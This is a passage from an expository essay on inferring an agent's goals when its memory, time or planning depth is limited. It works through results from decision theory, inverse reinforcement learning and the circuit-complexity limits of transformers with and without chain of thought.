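Camara proved that this problem arises for a large class of goals, including the square root of total income. Under a conjecture slightly stronger than P ≠ NP, any agent that chooses in polynomial time and satisfies the expected-utility axioms will sometimes get a share of the best possible score that shrinks towards zero as the number of decisions grows. The greedy method always gets at least half of the best possible score, but no continuous utility function explains its choices across all menus.

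So an observer who insists on a consistent utility function may misjudge both agents. An agent that takes 98 shared tickets looks indifferent to risk, even if it cares about the square root of its total and is bracketing to save time. The greedy agent chooses a shared ticket in whichever decision comes first and a private one in a later decision with the same odds, so its tastes seem to have changed even though it is pursuing one goal rather well.

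### Choosing from a list

Memory limits can also make choices look inconsistent. Salant (2011), in *Procedural Analysis of Choice Rules with Applications to Bounded Rationality*, models a chooser as a finite automaton that works through a list of options, and measures the complexity of a rule by the smallest number of states that can carry it out. (Rubinstein's automata for the repeated prisoner's dilemma used the same measure.)

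Suppose an agent ranks ten wines from best to worst, hears a list of some of them in any order, and has to choose the best one on the list. It can stop as soon as it hears its favourite. Until then, it has to remember the best wine so far. It can treat having heard only the worst wine the same as having heard nothing, because either way it will take the next one. If it can name the wine it has just heard without using a state for it, it needs nine states, one fewer than the number of wines. With fewer states, two of these nine situations would share one, and if the list then ended with the worst wine, the agent would give the same answer in both when the correct answers differ. By the same reasoning, 1,025 wines require 1,024 states, or ten bits.

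Salant proved that any rule simpler than utility maximisation produces *framing effects*, which here means that the agent's choice from the same options sometimes depends on their order. Perhaps the simplest example is *satisficing*, in which the agent takes the first option that is good enough, or the last one on the list if none is. This rule needs only one state. If Merlot and Rioja are both good enough, the agent picks whichever it hears first. To an observer who knew which wines were on offer but not their order, the agent could seem to prefer Merlot one day and Rioja the next.

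The theorem doesn't imply that the effects are large. With three bits, an agent has eight states, one too few for ten wines. It could save a state by treating the second-worst wine like the worst. It would then choose wrongly only when it heard the second-worst wine followed by the worst and nothing else. If the order of the list affects the agent's choice between its two favourite wines, the three-bit limit alone doesn't explain it, because the agent could have avoided the problem by using those bits better.

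Salant also asked which rules best trade off utility against the number of states. These rules are forms of satisficing in which the standard depends on what the agent has already seen, and they favour options near the beginning and end of the list. Salant cites similar patterns in California local elections, where candidates listed first on the ballot won more often than they would have if order made no difference, and those in the middle won less often. In Kellogg Insight's *Decisions, Decisions*, Salant is more cautious, describing these effects as what the analysis predicts for agents that make the best of limited cognitive resources. Voters can look back up the ballot, so it isn't obvious that memory limits them in the way the model assumes.

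Order can also affect choices for reasons unrelated to memory. *A Model of Choice from Lists* (Rubinstein and Salant, 2006) gives conditions under which someone always chooses either the first or the last of the options they like best. Such a person has an ordinary preference and uses the order only to break ties. Before attributing an order effect to memory, an observer should check that the agent isn't indifferent, for instance by adding a small payment to one of the options.

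The state count assumes that the agent hears each option once. *Slow and Easy* (Safonov, 2023) studies an agent that draws options at random from a menu, putting each one back before the next draw. If it can act at random, such an agent could choose well with a single state by accepting options very rarely. Suppose it accepts the best of three wines with probability 1 in 100 each time it is drawn, the second-best with probability 1 in 10,000, and the worst with probability 1 in a million. If all three are on the menu, it ends up with the best about 99% of the time, after roughly 300 draws on average. If only the worst is available, it takes about a million draws on average. To rule out this method, an observer needs to know the agent's time limit as well as its memory.

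### Paying for attention

Agents may also make mistakes because careful attention takes effort. In 2015 the economists Andrew Caplin and Mark Dean published a test for such agents. The observer needs to know how often the agent takes each action in each state of the world, but not how the agent pays attention or how much effort that takes.

Suppose half the parts on a production line are faulty. An inspector passes 90% of the sound parts and 30% of the faulty ones. An observer who assumed perfect attention might conclude that the inspector likes to let some faulty parts through. Caplin and Dean only require that the inspector makes the best use of whatever they notice. Whenever the agent takes action $a$, switching to another action $b$ on all those occasions must not raise its average utility:

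$$\sum_{\omega}\mu(\omega)\,P(a\mid\omega)\,\bigl[u(a,\omega)-u(b,\omega)\bigr]\ge 0.$$

Here $\mu(\omega)$ is the probability of state $\omega$, and $P(a\mid\omega)$ is how often the agent takes action $a$ in that state.

The condition narrows down the inspector's goal. Let $g$ be what they gain by passing a sound part instead of rejecting it, and $\ell$ what they lose by passing a faulty one. Passing the parts they pass must be at least as good for them as rejecting those parts, so $0.9g\ge 0.3\ell$, and rejecting the others must be at least as good as passing them, so $0.7\ell\ge 0.1g$. If $g>0$, then $\ell$ must be between $g/7$ and $3g$. The observer can therefore reject the explanation that the inspector loses ten times as much by passing a faulty part as they gain by passing a sound one.

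The condition also rules out an inspector who wants to pass faulty parts and reject sound ones, because reversing the signs of $g$ and $\ell$ violates both inequalities. But this depends on assuming that the inspector uses information well, and the condition still allows an inspector who doesn't care either way.

Another condition involves decisions with different stakes. Suppose the inspector earns $1 for each correct decision on some days and $2 on others, wants only the money, and gets 80% right for $1 but 70% right for $2. One decision of each kind then earns them $2.20 in total, on average. If they had given the $2 decision the attention they gave the $1 decision, and vice versa, they would have averaged $2.30 for the same total effort, so no cost of attention explains the pattern. Caplin and Dean proved that, for a known utility function, some cost of attention explains the data exactly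 when the agent can't gain by switching actions or by reallocating attention in this way.

Effort can vary between people as well as between tasks. Bossaerts, Ioannidis and colleagues model a market in *How Computational Complexity Can Restore General Equilibrium in Markets with Indivisible Goods*. They find that when the budget problem is hard, buyers with identical preferences may demand different things because they put different amounts of effort into solving it. An observer who ignored effort would conclude that the buyers had different tastes.

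The data can rule out more goals if the observer knows that the agent has a fixed limit and that using its capacity up to that limit takes no effort. Suppose the inspector gets 70% right for $1 and 80% right for $2. If attention takes effort, this is easy to explain, because more money makes it worth trying harder. But if the inspector can get 80% right within a fixed limit without effort, an inspector who wanted only the money would do so for $1 too.

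## Inferring a goal when the agent's limits are part of the model

An observer can build a memory or time limit into a model of how the agent chooses, instead of using the limit to rule out explanations. The observer predicts what an agent with that limit would do under each possible goal, then compares the predictions with what the agent did. To make these predictions, the observer needs to know what it means to pursue a goal well when the agent often can't find the best action.

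### The best program a machine can run

In 1995, Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, proposed judging an agent's whole program instead of its separate actions. A machine $M$ can run some finite set of programs, $\mathcal{L}_M$. Each program $l$ produces a policy when it runs on $M$, written $\mathrm{Agent}(l,M)$, and the policies that the machine can produce are

$$\mathrm{Feasible}(M)=\{\mathrm{Agent}(l,M) : l\in\mathcal{L}_M\}.$$

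This set is much smaller than the set of computable policies, because a feasible policy has to deliver each action on time. Let $V(l,M,\mathbf{E})$ be the average utility that the program earns across the environments $\mathbf{E}$ that the agent may meet. A perfectly rational agent follows the best of all policies, whether or not its machine can produce it. A *bounded-optimal* agent runs the best program its machine has room and time for:

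$$l_{\mathrm{opt}}=\arg\max_{l\in\mathcal{L}_M} V(l,M,\mathbf{E}).$$

A computer with 8 megabytes of program memory can hold $2^{2^{26}}$ different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. At least one of them would score best in tournament chess against a given group of grandmasters, though nobody knows which. A program that searched every game to its end would find perfect moves but lose on time, so it would not be the best.

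Russell and Subramanian solved simpler cases, such as that of a machine that reads the address on each letter and has to send it to a bin before the next letter arrives. Suppose it has three ways of reading an address, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds, and acting on their answers earns 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 on average. If the time available is known to be 8 seconds, the machine should use the slowest method. But if the next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next 10 seconds, the slowest method has only a 30% chance of finishing and earns 0.21 on average, while the 5-second method has a 50% chance and earns 0.25. No sequence of the three methods earns more than 0.25, and none that earns 0.25 ever gets an answer from the slowest method. So a machine that doesn't use its most accurate method may still be sorting the mail as well as it can.

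In 2012, Orseau and Ring, in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, gave a version with explicit limits on time and length. The agent may take at most $\tilde t$ elementary steps per action, and it has $\tilde l$ bits for its program and working memory together:

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi\in\Pi^{\tilde t,\tilde l}} V(\pi).$$

At each step the agent produces an action and its next policy, which has to meet the same limits. If the agent runs out of time, a default action takes effect.

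Orseau and Ring then drop the assumption that the agent has its own computer. The environment runs the agent along with everything else, so it determines how much computing the agent can do. Only the length of the initial program has a fixed limit. The agent may grow after the first step, so an observer who knows the program's initial length can't rely on that figure later.

Under either definition, the best program for a goal need not represent that goal. In one of Orseau and Ring's examples, the agent is a block of cells in a simulated grid, and its utility is 1 as long as a certain pattern in the block survives. The best initial program might store nothing about utility and simply avoid whatever could destroy the pattern.

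These definitions are hard to use directly. Das, who wants to apply bounded optimality to models of markets, points out that the best program is typically intractable to find and depends on which problems one expects the agent to face. Goal-inference methods therefore usually assume a particular planner instead, with a number that controls how long it runs.

### Reasoning back to the goal

Let $R$ be the agent's reward function, $\beta$ its budget for planning, and $a_t$ the action it takes in state $s_t$. If the observer thinks that the goal and the budget are independent, Bayes' rule gives the probability of each pair after $T$ actions:

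$$P(R,\beta\mid a_{1:T})\propto P(R)\,P(\beta)\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(a_t\mid s_t,R,\beta).$$

Summing over budgets gives the probability of each goal. If the observer knows the budget exactly, $P(\beta)$ is 1 for that budget and 0 for the rest. If the observer knows only an upper limit, several smaller budgets remain possible, because agents don't always use their full budget.

Many methods have no such budget. They assume *Boltzmann rationality*, under which an agent makes random errors and makes costly ones less often. It chooses action $a$ with probability

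$$P(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{\alpha Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\alpha Q(s,a')}},$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the true value of the action, including its later consequences, and $\alpha$ measures how reliable the agent is. At $\alpha=0$ the agent acts at random. If one of two actions is better by 1, an agent with $\alpha=1$ picks it 73% of the time and an agent with $\alpha=3$ picks it 95% of the time.

Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, object that these probabilities depend on how good an action is but not on how hard that is to work out. They imagine an agent that chooses an orange star over a blue one when both are easy to reach. In another maze, the best route to the orange star is just as short but harder to find, and the agent goes to the blue star. No reward function makes both choices optimal. The Boltzmann model doesn't explain the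 difference either, because each route has the same value in both mazes.

### Two rewards in a corridor

An agent stands in a corridor with a small reward 2 steps to its left. It has always taken this reward when it was the only one. Now there is another reward 6 steps to its right, and the observer doesn't know how much the agent values it.

Suppose the left reward is worth 1, each step costs 0.1, and the right reward is equally likely to be worth 0.5 or 3. After the cost of walking, the left reward is worth 0.8 and the right one either −0.1 or 2.4. The agent compares every reward within a certain number of steps and ignores anything further away. It would then behave as follows:

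| Value of the right reward | Agent looks 3 steps ahead | Agent looks 6 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Goes left | Goes left |
| 3 | Goes left | Goes right |

The agent goes left. If it looks 6 steps ahead, it prefers the left reward, so the right one must be worth 0.5. If it looks only 3 steps ahead, it would have gone left in either case, so we learn nothing about the right reward. An observer who gave the two horizons even odds can rule out one of the four combinations of horizon and reward, the one with a 6-step horizon and a larger right reward. The other three are equally likely, so the probability that the right reward is larger falls from a half to a third, and the probability of the short horizon rises from a half to two thirds.

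Knowing that the agent can plan only 3 steps ahead rules out every explanation in which it compared the two rewards by planning, but leaves more possible goals than assuming perfect rationality does. An observer who assumed a perfect planner would conclude that the agent prefers the left reward, whereas one who knows the limit has to allow that the agent might prefer the right one if it could see that far. A limit can only shorten the full list of goal-and-procedure pairs, but the assumption of perfect rationality had already removed most of that list, including pairs that were true of the agent. Learning about a limit can therefore rightly make an observer less sure of the goal.

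The Boltzmann model does badly here because it treats the agent's errors as independent. With $\alpha=1$, the agent should go left 71% of the time if the right reward is worth 0.5 and 17% of the time if it is worth 3. After ten trips to the left, an observer using this model would put the chance that the right reward is worth 3 below one in a million. But a planner with a 3-step horizon makes the same mistake on every trip, so the last nine trips provide no further evidence, and the observer becomes more and more certain of something that may be false.

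Suppose instead that the agent looks only 3 steps ahead and reliably goes right. Planning from the starting point can't explain this, because the only reward within 3 steps is on the left. The agent may be following a cue, such as a smell, or a stored value that marks going right as good. To tell which, the observer could remove the right-hand reward along with its smell. An agent that follows the smell would then go left, while one that relies on a stored value would go right at least once more.

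### Inferring goals from partial plans

Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, put limited search into a working method. They assume that the agent plans a little, acts, and plans again:

1. The agent draws a search budget at random. In the main experiments, it has a 5% chance of a lapse at each state it considers, and it stops searching at the second lapse. This gives it an average budget of 38 states.
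2. It spends the budget on a version of A*, a standard search method. It favours states with a low total $f(s,g)$, which is the cost of getting to state $s$ plus an estimate of the remaining distance to the goal $g$. The next state it examines is $s$ with probability proportional to $e^{-f(s,g)/\gamma}$, where $\gamma$ controls how erratic the search is.
3. It follows the plan to the last state it selected. When it gets there, or something unexpected happens, it draws a new budget and starts again.

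Zhi-Xuan and colleagues infer the goal with an algorithm they call Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS). It keeps a collection of hypotheses, each made up of a goal and a partial plan. After each observation, it gives more weight to the hypotheses that predicted the observation and replaces the weakest ones. It extends a hypothesis's partial plan only when the agent has reached the end of that plan, so it never has to plan the whole route to every goal in advance.

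In one of their tasks, an agent moves through a maze to collect one of three gems, using keys that can each open a door only once. In one run, the agent spends its first key on a door that brings it closer to the blue gem. It needed to collect two other keys first, so it can no longer reach the gem. A perfect planner that wanted the blue gem wouldn't have done this, but an agent that looked only a few moves ahead might, and SIPS infers that the blue gem was the goal.

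They compared SIPS with Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes Boltzmann errors and calculates how good each state is for each goal. Most tasks had too many states to calculate this for all of them, so they used two approximate versions. The ordinary version sampled states at random. The "oracle" version received the agents' paths in advance, which no real observer could, and concentrated on the states along them. The table gives the share of runs in which each method ranked the true goal first after three quarters of the run, and the average computing time per step.

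| Task | Possible goals | SIPS | Ordinary version | Oracle version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 67% (2.6 s) | 92% (0.16 s) | 86% (0.12 s) |
| Doors, keys and gems | 3 | 74% (0.86 s) | 33% (154 s) | 80% (7.0 s) |
| Spelling words with blocks | 5 | 91% (4.2 s) | 56% (64 s) | 96% (2.1 s) |
| Attacks on computer servers | 20 | 87% (28 s) | 5% (1,069 s) | 100% (6.0 s) |

The taxi task has only 125 states, so calculating everything in advance is easy, and the ordinary version beats SIPS. In the gem and server tasks, the ordinary version does no better than guessing. By this stage the oracle version beats SIPS on all four tasks, although SIPS was ahead on three of them a quarter of the way through the run. Most of SIPS's advantage over the ordinary version may therefore come from avoiding computation rather than from modelling the agent's mistakes more accurately. The imperfect runs also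 came from the agent model that SIPS assumes.

A comparison with human judgement is more informative about mistakes. Eight people watched ten runs, six of them clumsy or unsuccessful, and judged how likely each goal was as the run went on. Their judgements correlated at 0.89 with the estimates from SIPS and at 0.51 with those from the oracle version. In one run, the agent turned back to fetch a second key. The people's judgements and SIPS's estimates then shifted to the blue gem, but the oracle version's estimates still favoured the yellow one, because it assumes random errors, under which an agent quite often undoes what it has just done. This was a small pilot, and it measured agreement with people, who may share any wrong assumptions built into SIPS.

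The distribution of budgets in SIPS has no upper limit. With an average budget of 38 states, about 3% of searches would cover more than 100. If an observer knew that the agent could examine only 100, they could cut the distribution off there. A memory limit might justify the cut, since A* normally stores the states it has examined. The gem task has about 100,000 states, so identifying each one takes 17 bits, and an agent with 1,700 bits of working memory can store only 100.

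### Inferring the budget as well

SIPS assumes a distribution of budgets and doesn't learn how much a particular agent plans. Jacob and colleagues infer budgets and goals together, from the behaviour of several agents or groups that share a reward function. For group $i$, they average the predictions of a planner over its possible running times:

$$P(a\mid s)=\sum_{\beta}P(\beta\mid\eta_i)\;\pi(a\mid s;R_\theta,\beta).$$

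Here $\theta$ describes the common reward and $\eta_i$ describes how the group's budget varies. The method finds the values of $\theta$ and $\eta$ that make the observed actions most likely, allowing for prior beliefs. To reduce computation, it uses *anytime* algorithms, which can stop at any point and return an answer. Running a planner separately for each budget from 1 to 20 would take 210 rounds of computation. A single run of 20 rounds gives the same predictions because it passes through all the shorter runs.

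They tested the method in simulated mazes, a game of describing colours, and chess. The table shows how often each model predicted the agent's next move or, in the colour game, which colour the speaker meant.

| Task | Inferred search budget | Rival with an inferred parameter | No search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | 44% | 20% | 5% |
| Colours, players grouped by skill | 84.0% | 83.9% | 83.3% |
| Colours, rounds grouped by difficulty | 82.7% | 83.5% | 83.3% |
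| Chess, moves grouped by the player's rating | 44.2% | 43.8% | 42.1% |

In the mazes and the colour game, the comparison model is a Boltzmann model. In chess, it is a fixed-length search with an inferred parameter that sets how closely the search keeps to moves people usually play.

The large gain is in the mazes. Jacob and colleagues simulated five agents that looked 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 moves ahead, then inferred these budgets and how much the agents valued each of five exits. Their method recovered the budgets almost perfectly, while the Boltzmann model showed no clear difference between the agents. But their method predicted fewer than half of the moves, and they suggest that the remaining errors come entirely from the inferred rewards. The method was therefore much better at inferring budgets than goals, even though the data came from the same model it assumes.

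The other two tasks use human data. In the colour game, a speaker sees three colours and describes one so that a listener can pick it out. The budget is the number of times the speaker reasons about how the listener would interpret the words. Including the budget in the model barely changes the accuracy, but the inferred budgets make sense. The weakest players seem to use words literally, while the stronger ones sometimes consider how the listener will interpret them, but only in the hardest rounds.

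In chess, Jacob and colleagues first learned how to value positions from about 6 million moves and then fitted only the budget, so their results offer a check on the inferred budget but not on goal inference. An observer can look up the time allowed in a game without any inference, and the inferred amount of search was higher in slower games, where players have more time per move. It was also higher for stronger players and for people facing stronger opponents.

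### False beliefs and temptation

The same approach works for limits that have little to do with search. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, model agents that may have false beliefs and may give in to temptation. They model temptation with *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a reward $d$ days away counts for $1/(1+kd)$ of its value. With $k=1$, someone prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, because the $110 feels like $55. They also prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, because those feel like $3.44 and $3.23, but when the thirtieth day comes they will switch to preferring the $100.

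Some agents expect their preferences to change and others don't. In one example, Alice sets off for a vegetarian café by the shortest route. The route passes a doughnut shop, and she ends up eating there. She is *naive*, since she plans as if her later self will share her present preferences. Beth has similar tastes but is *sophisticated*. She foresees the temptation and takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

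Evans and colleagues then look at an agent that eats at the doughnut shop twice and on a third trip takes the long way round to the café. A model with only random noise implies that the agent prefers doughnuts and made the third trip by accident. Their own model gives a probability of 0.59 that it prefers the café. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54% also thought it preferred the café, with a stated margin of 7 points. This counts against the idea that people simply take the most frequent choice to be the preferred one, though it doesn't show a clear majority for the café.

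An observer who allows for several kinds of limit at once also has more explanations to choose between. Beth's detour also passes a noodle shop. If that shop is closed, she may have wanted noodles and not known it was closed. Without background information, both the model and human judges rated false beliefs and plain preferences as more likely explanations of such paths than temptation. Temptation explains Alice's path only if she values the café more than the doughnut shop, but not by so much that she could resist the doughnuts. Because this is true for only a narrow range of values, this explanation starts with a low probability.

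### When goal and budget can be separated

In the corridor, one trip to the left isn't enough to infer both how far ahead the agent looks and what it wants, but a second trial might be. Suppose the observer moves the right-hand reward from 6 steps away to 3, so that an agent with either horizon can find it. If the agent now goes right, the right-hand reward must be the larger one, and the earlier trip to the left shows that the agent wasn't looking 6 steps ahead. If it goes left again, the right-hand reward must be the smaller one, and the agent's horizon is still unknown.

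The second trial helps because it changes how hard the reward is to find without changing what the reward is. If every reward is within 3 steps, the two horizons always lead to the same behaviour. If the right-hand reward is always out of reach, its value never affects what the agent does. Jacob and colleagues get similar variation by comparing agents that want the same thing but search for different lengths of time.

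Uncertainty can help too. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) studies people who make yes-or-no decisions without knowing all the facts, and whose preferences are a trade-off between two kinds of mistake. It concludes that these preferences are easier to identify when the decisions are more uncertain, and that an observer can then identify them exactly even if the person decides imperfectly. For example, if every patient is obviously ill or well, doctors with very different priorities will treat the same people. But if a doctor treats everyone with at least a 20% chance of being ill, that suggests they consider a missed illness four times as bad as an unnecessary treatment.

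All these methods assume that the planner prefers the better of the options it finds, which rules out the reversed pairs of planner and reward.

### When the observer misjudges the budget

Suppose the agent in the corridor looks 3 steps ahead but the observer thinks it looks 6. When the agent goes left, the observer concludes that it prefers the left-hand reward, which may be false. In this example, the opposite mistake usually just wastes evidence. If the agent looks 6 steps ahead but the observer thinks it looks 3, the observer learns nothing when the agent goes left, even though the choice reveals a preference. But if the agent goes right, the observer will look for a smell that isn't there to explain the choice.

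Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested something similar in the gem task. They varied how many states the agents examined on average, while SIPS kept assuming an average of 38. SIPS ranked the true goal first in 53% of runs when the real average was 8 states, 60% at 18, and 73% at both 38 and 76. Part of the drop occurs because agents that search less behave more erratically, so their goals are harder to infer even with the right assumption. On paths from five people, whose real planning method is unknown, SIPS was right in 79% of cases.

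The pattern can also be reversed. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019) describes a robot that infers what a person, Alice, wants by observing the condition of a room she has been using. If a vase is still intact, she probably took care not to break it. The robot performed worse when it assumed that Alice's planning horizon was shorter than it really was. When it assumed too long a horizon, it still learned what to avoid, because a vase that has survived for longer is stronger evidence that she cared about it.

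Theoretical results are more pessimistic. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, consider an observer who assumes that a rule $f$ turns rewards into behaviour when the actual rule is $g$. If the true reward is $R^*$, the observer sees the policy $g(R^*)$ and infers some reward $R_h$ with $f(R_h)=g(R^*)$. The inference is reliable only if every $R_h$ that fits is close to $R^*$, using a distance that is zero if the two rewards rank all policies in the same order. They conclude that a very mild mistake about the rule can lead to a very large mistake about the reward.

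A small error about an agent's discount factor can lead to a large error about its goal. Suppose an agent values a reward one step later at 0.91 of its present worth, but the observer thinks the figure is 0.9. Suppose also that the agent always leaves a certain room after one step. The observer could add 900 to the inferred reward for entering the room and subtract 1,000 for leaving it. At a discount factor of 0.9 these changes cancel out, so the observer's model fits the behaviour as well as before. At 0.91 they don't, and each visit appears to lower the agent's total reward by 10. If its real rewards are around 1 or 2, anyone who used the inferred reward to help the agent would keep it out of the room for no reason.

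*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) showed that, for models with this freedom, only the exact discount factor guarantees that the inferred reward has the right optimal policies. It presumed that a nearly correct factor would lead to similar policies. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that this is not guaranteed, however small the error in the factor.

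*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) gives a milder result. It limits the error in the inferred reward by how far the assumed behaviour differs from the real behaviour, and that difference grows at most in proportion to the bias in the discount factor. Skalse and Abate reply that such work measures distance in a way that can make opposite rewards look similar, and that it assumes one reward fits the data best, which is rarely true. In the room example, many rewards fit equally well. But an observer with good reason to think that no reward is near 900 could reject the strange ones. So the pessimistic theorems describe what an observer can guarantee, not how large the error usually is.

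A discount factor is also a poor substitute for a planning limit. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, note that discounting shrinks distant rewards but never cuts them off. Suppose walking is free and the agent in the corridor halves a reward's value for each step needed to reach it. The left-hand reward of 1 is then worth 1/4, and a right-hand reward of 100 is worth 100/64, or about 1.6, so the agent goes right. An agent that looks only 3 steps ahead goes left however large the right-hand reward is. An observer who assumed that this second agent also halved rewards at each step, with no planning limit, would wrongly conclude that the right-hand reward is worth less than 16.

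Limits on something other than computation can cause similar confusion. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, a rational agent close to the end of its task will choose a risky action if its remaining budget for acting is small enough. An observer who didn't know the budget was running out might conclude that the agent enjoys risk.

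### Budgets that change from one moment to the next

Much of the earlier work gave each agent a single planning depth. Kim and colleagues cite evidence that people plan less far ahead under time pressure, and a 2025 experiment in which people adjusted their planning depth to the task. An agent's maximum planning depth is therefore not a good guide to how far ahead it planned on a given occasion. Kim and colleagues also describe other 2025 work that infers biases in people's attention and estimates how skilled demonstrators are.

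Their own method lets the depth depend on the situation. They used data from 52 people who crossed a simulated road and 47 who overtook cars on a simulated motorway. From each set of data they learned one reward function and trained four planners on it. In the road task, the planners add up the reward over 2, 3, 5 or 10 steps. For anything later they rely on a learned estimate, much like the stored value in the corridor. Finally, Kim and colleagues fitted a mixture of the four planners that can change from moment to moment. The table shows how often each method predicted people's actions in episodes it hadn't seen:

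| Method | Crossing the road | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method, unlimited horizon | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| Mixture of depths, fixed during an episode | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| Mixture of depths, varying with the situation | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Imitation without any reward | 68.9% | 79.4% |

Allowing for limited foresight clearly improves the predictions, but plain imitation, which doesn't infer a goal, predicts better still. The inferred reward also changes very little. Its correlation with the standard method's reward is about 0.75 in the road task and 0.86 in the overtaking task, while repeated runs of the same method correlate with each other at 0.80 to 0.88. Part of the reason may be that Kim and colleagues fit the varying mixture only after learning the reward, so what they learn about a person's depth can't correct the inferred goal. They found that learning both together predicted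 people's actions less well.

Nobody knows these people's true rewards or measured how far ahead they were looking, so we can't tell from the data which version is closer. On the motorway, a measure of how much people's inferred depth changed near another car agreed only weakly between training runs, with values of 0.17 to 0.28. Kim and colleagues suggest testing the inferred depth by putting the same person under time pressure. The experimenter would then control the limit directly and could check whether the inferred depth falls while the inferred reward stays the same.

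## Neural networks of known architecture

Kim and colleagues had to estimate how far ahead people were looking. A neural network's design fixes how many sequential steps it takes and how many numbers it can store along the way. An observer who has the design can count both, and so can start from known limits when inferring the network's goals.

### Layers and context

Most large language models are *transformers*, which *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes as a stack of layers. The network receives a sequence of *tokens* (words or parts of words) and turns each one into a list of numbers. Each layer then updates all the lists in two steps. First, *attention* gives each position in the sequence a weighted mixture of information from other positions. Then a further calculation transforms each list separately. After the last layer, the network outputs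 a new token.

A layer processes all positions at the same time, so a longer text takes more computation but not more sequential steps. In an 80-layer network, a chain of dependent steps in a single pass can run through at most 80 layers.

To write a longer answer, the network adds each new token to its input and runs again. Its context window holds a limited number of tokens (Kolaitis and Sengupta give 256,000 as an example). These tokens are the network's working memory, because nothing else carries over from one pass to the next. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each one takes about 16.6 bits, so a full window holds about 4.25 million bits, or half a megabyte. Real systems also store results from earlier passes, but only to avoid recomputing them from the tokens.

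### What one pass can compute

Complexity theorists compare such networks to *threshold circuits*, which combine gates for "and", "or" and "not" with majority gates. A majority gate takes any number of inputs and outputs 1 if more than half of them are 1. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that such circuits can solve when the longest chain of gates has a fixed length and the number of gates grows at most polynomially with the length of the input. Circuits within these limits can multiply and divide long numbers.

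In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022), William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal placed transformers in the class TC⁰. Their result assumes that the network has a fixed number of layers and computes with numbers whose length in bits grows only logarithmically with the input length. *Circuit Complexity of Hierarchical Knowledge Tracing and Implications for Log-Precision Transformers* (2026) points out that, under these assumptions, the network cannot compute any function outside TC⁰ in a single pass.

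The assumption about bits is fairly realistic, since the base-2 logarithm of 256,000 is about 18 and many networks use 16 bits per number. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) puts a pass in the same class even with far more precision than anyone would use in practice. If the number of bits stays constant as the input grows, a pass fits in AC⁰, a smaller class without majority gates, according to *LED* (2026).

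TC⁰ probably excludes the problem of giving the final order of five numbered cups in a row after someone repeatedly swaps two of them. An agent that updates the order after each swap needs only seven bits of working memory, because there are 120 possible orders, but it also needs as many sequential steps as there are swaps. If TC⁰ is smaller than the class NC¹, as complexity theorists generally believe, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve this problem in one pass for every number of swaps.

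A similar limit seems to apply to route planning. *Let Me Think!* (2025) describes the common conjecture that TC⁰ circuits can't determine whether two points in a graph are connected. If the conjecture is true, an observer can reject the explanation that a network finds routes through maps of any size in a single pass.

But these results concern inputs that grow without limit. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) ask how much a fixed number of layers can do with shorter inputs. A network can combine neighbouring swaps into pairs, pairs into fours, and so on, so 1,024 swaps take only ten rounds. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that a number of layers proportional to the logarithm of the input length is enough for problems like this one and for graph connectivity.

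Their figures for particular networks are less clear. In their introduction, they estimate that 32 layers can handle strings of up to 107 symbols, and 80 layers up to 440,000. But the network in their main theorem needs nine layers plus eight for each doubling of the length, so it could handle only 4 symbols with 32 layers and 256 with 80. Neither pair of figures is a lower bound on the layers needed, so an observer can't use them to tell at what length a real network must fail.

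A network may also be right most of the time without computing the function exactly. If nearly all the swaps involve the same two cups, the network can usually get the order right by checking whether the number of swaps is odd or even. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) cites evidence that leading language models solve connectivity almost perfectly on small graphs, and that the task becomes harder for transformers to learn as graphs grow. So if a model produces a good route on one small map, the fact that it belongs to TC⁰ is no reason to doubt that it planned the route.

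### Writing out intermediate steps

A language model can write intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before its answer. In the cup problem, it could write down the new order after each swap, so each pass only has to handle one swap.

Writing tokens before answering lets a model carry out longer chains of dependent steps. Attention in layer 10 can use what layer 9 produced at other positions, but nothing from higher layers, so a chain longer than the stack of layers has to pass through a written token, which goes back in at the bottom. If an 80-layer model writes 500 tokens before answering, the longest possible chain grows from 80 layers to about 40,000.

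The gain depends on how the number of written steps grows with the length of the input:

| Written steps | Problems the network can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Logarithmic in the input length | Only problems in L, which need very little memory |
| Proportional to the input length | At least everything a finite automaton can recognise |
| Polynomial in the input length | Exactly the problems in P |

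The second and third rows come from *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), and *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) restates the result in the last row. *LED* gives a tighter limit for a logarithmic number of steps, showing that the network stays in TC⁰ under one common way of rounding numbers. The cup problem in general therefore needs more than a handful of written steps, and one step per swap is enough.

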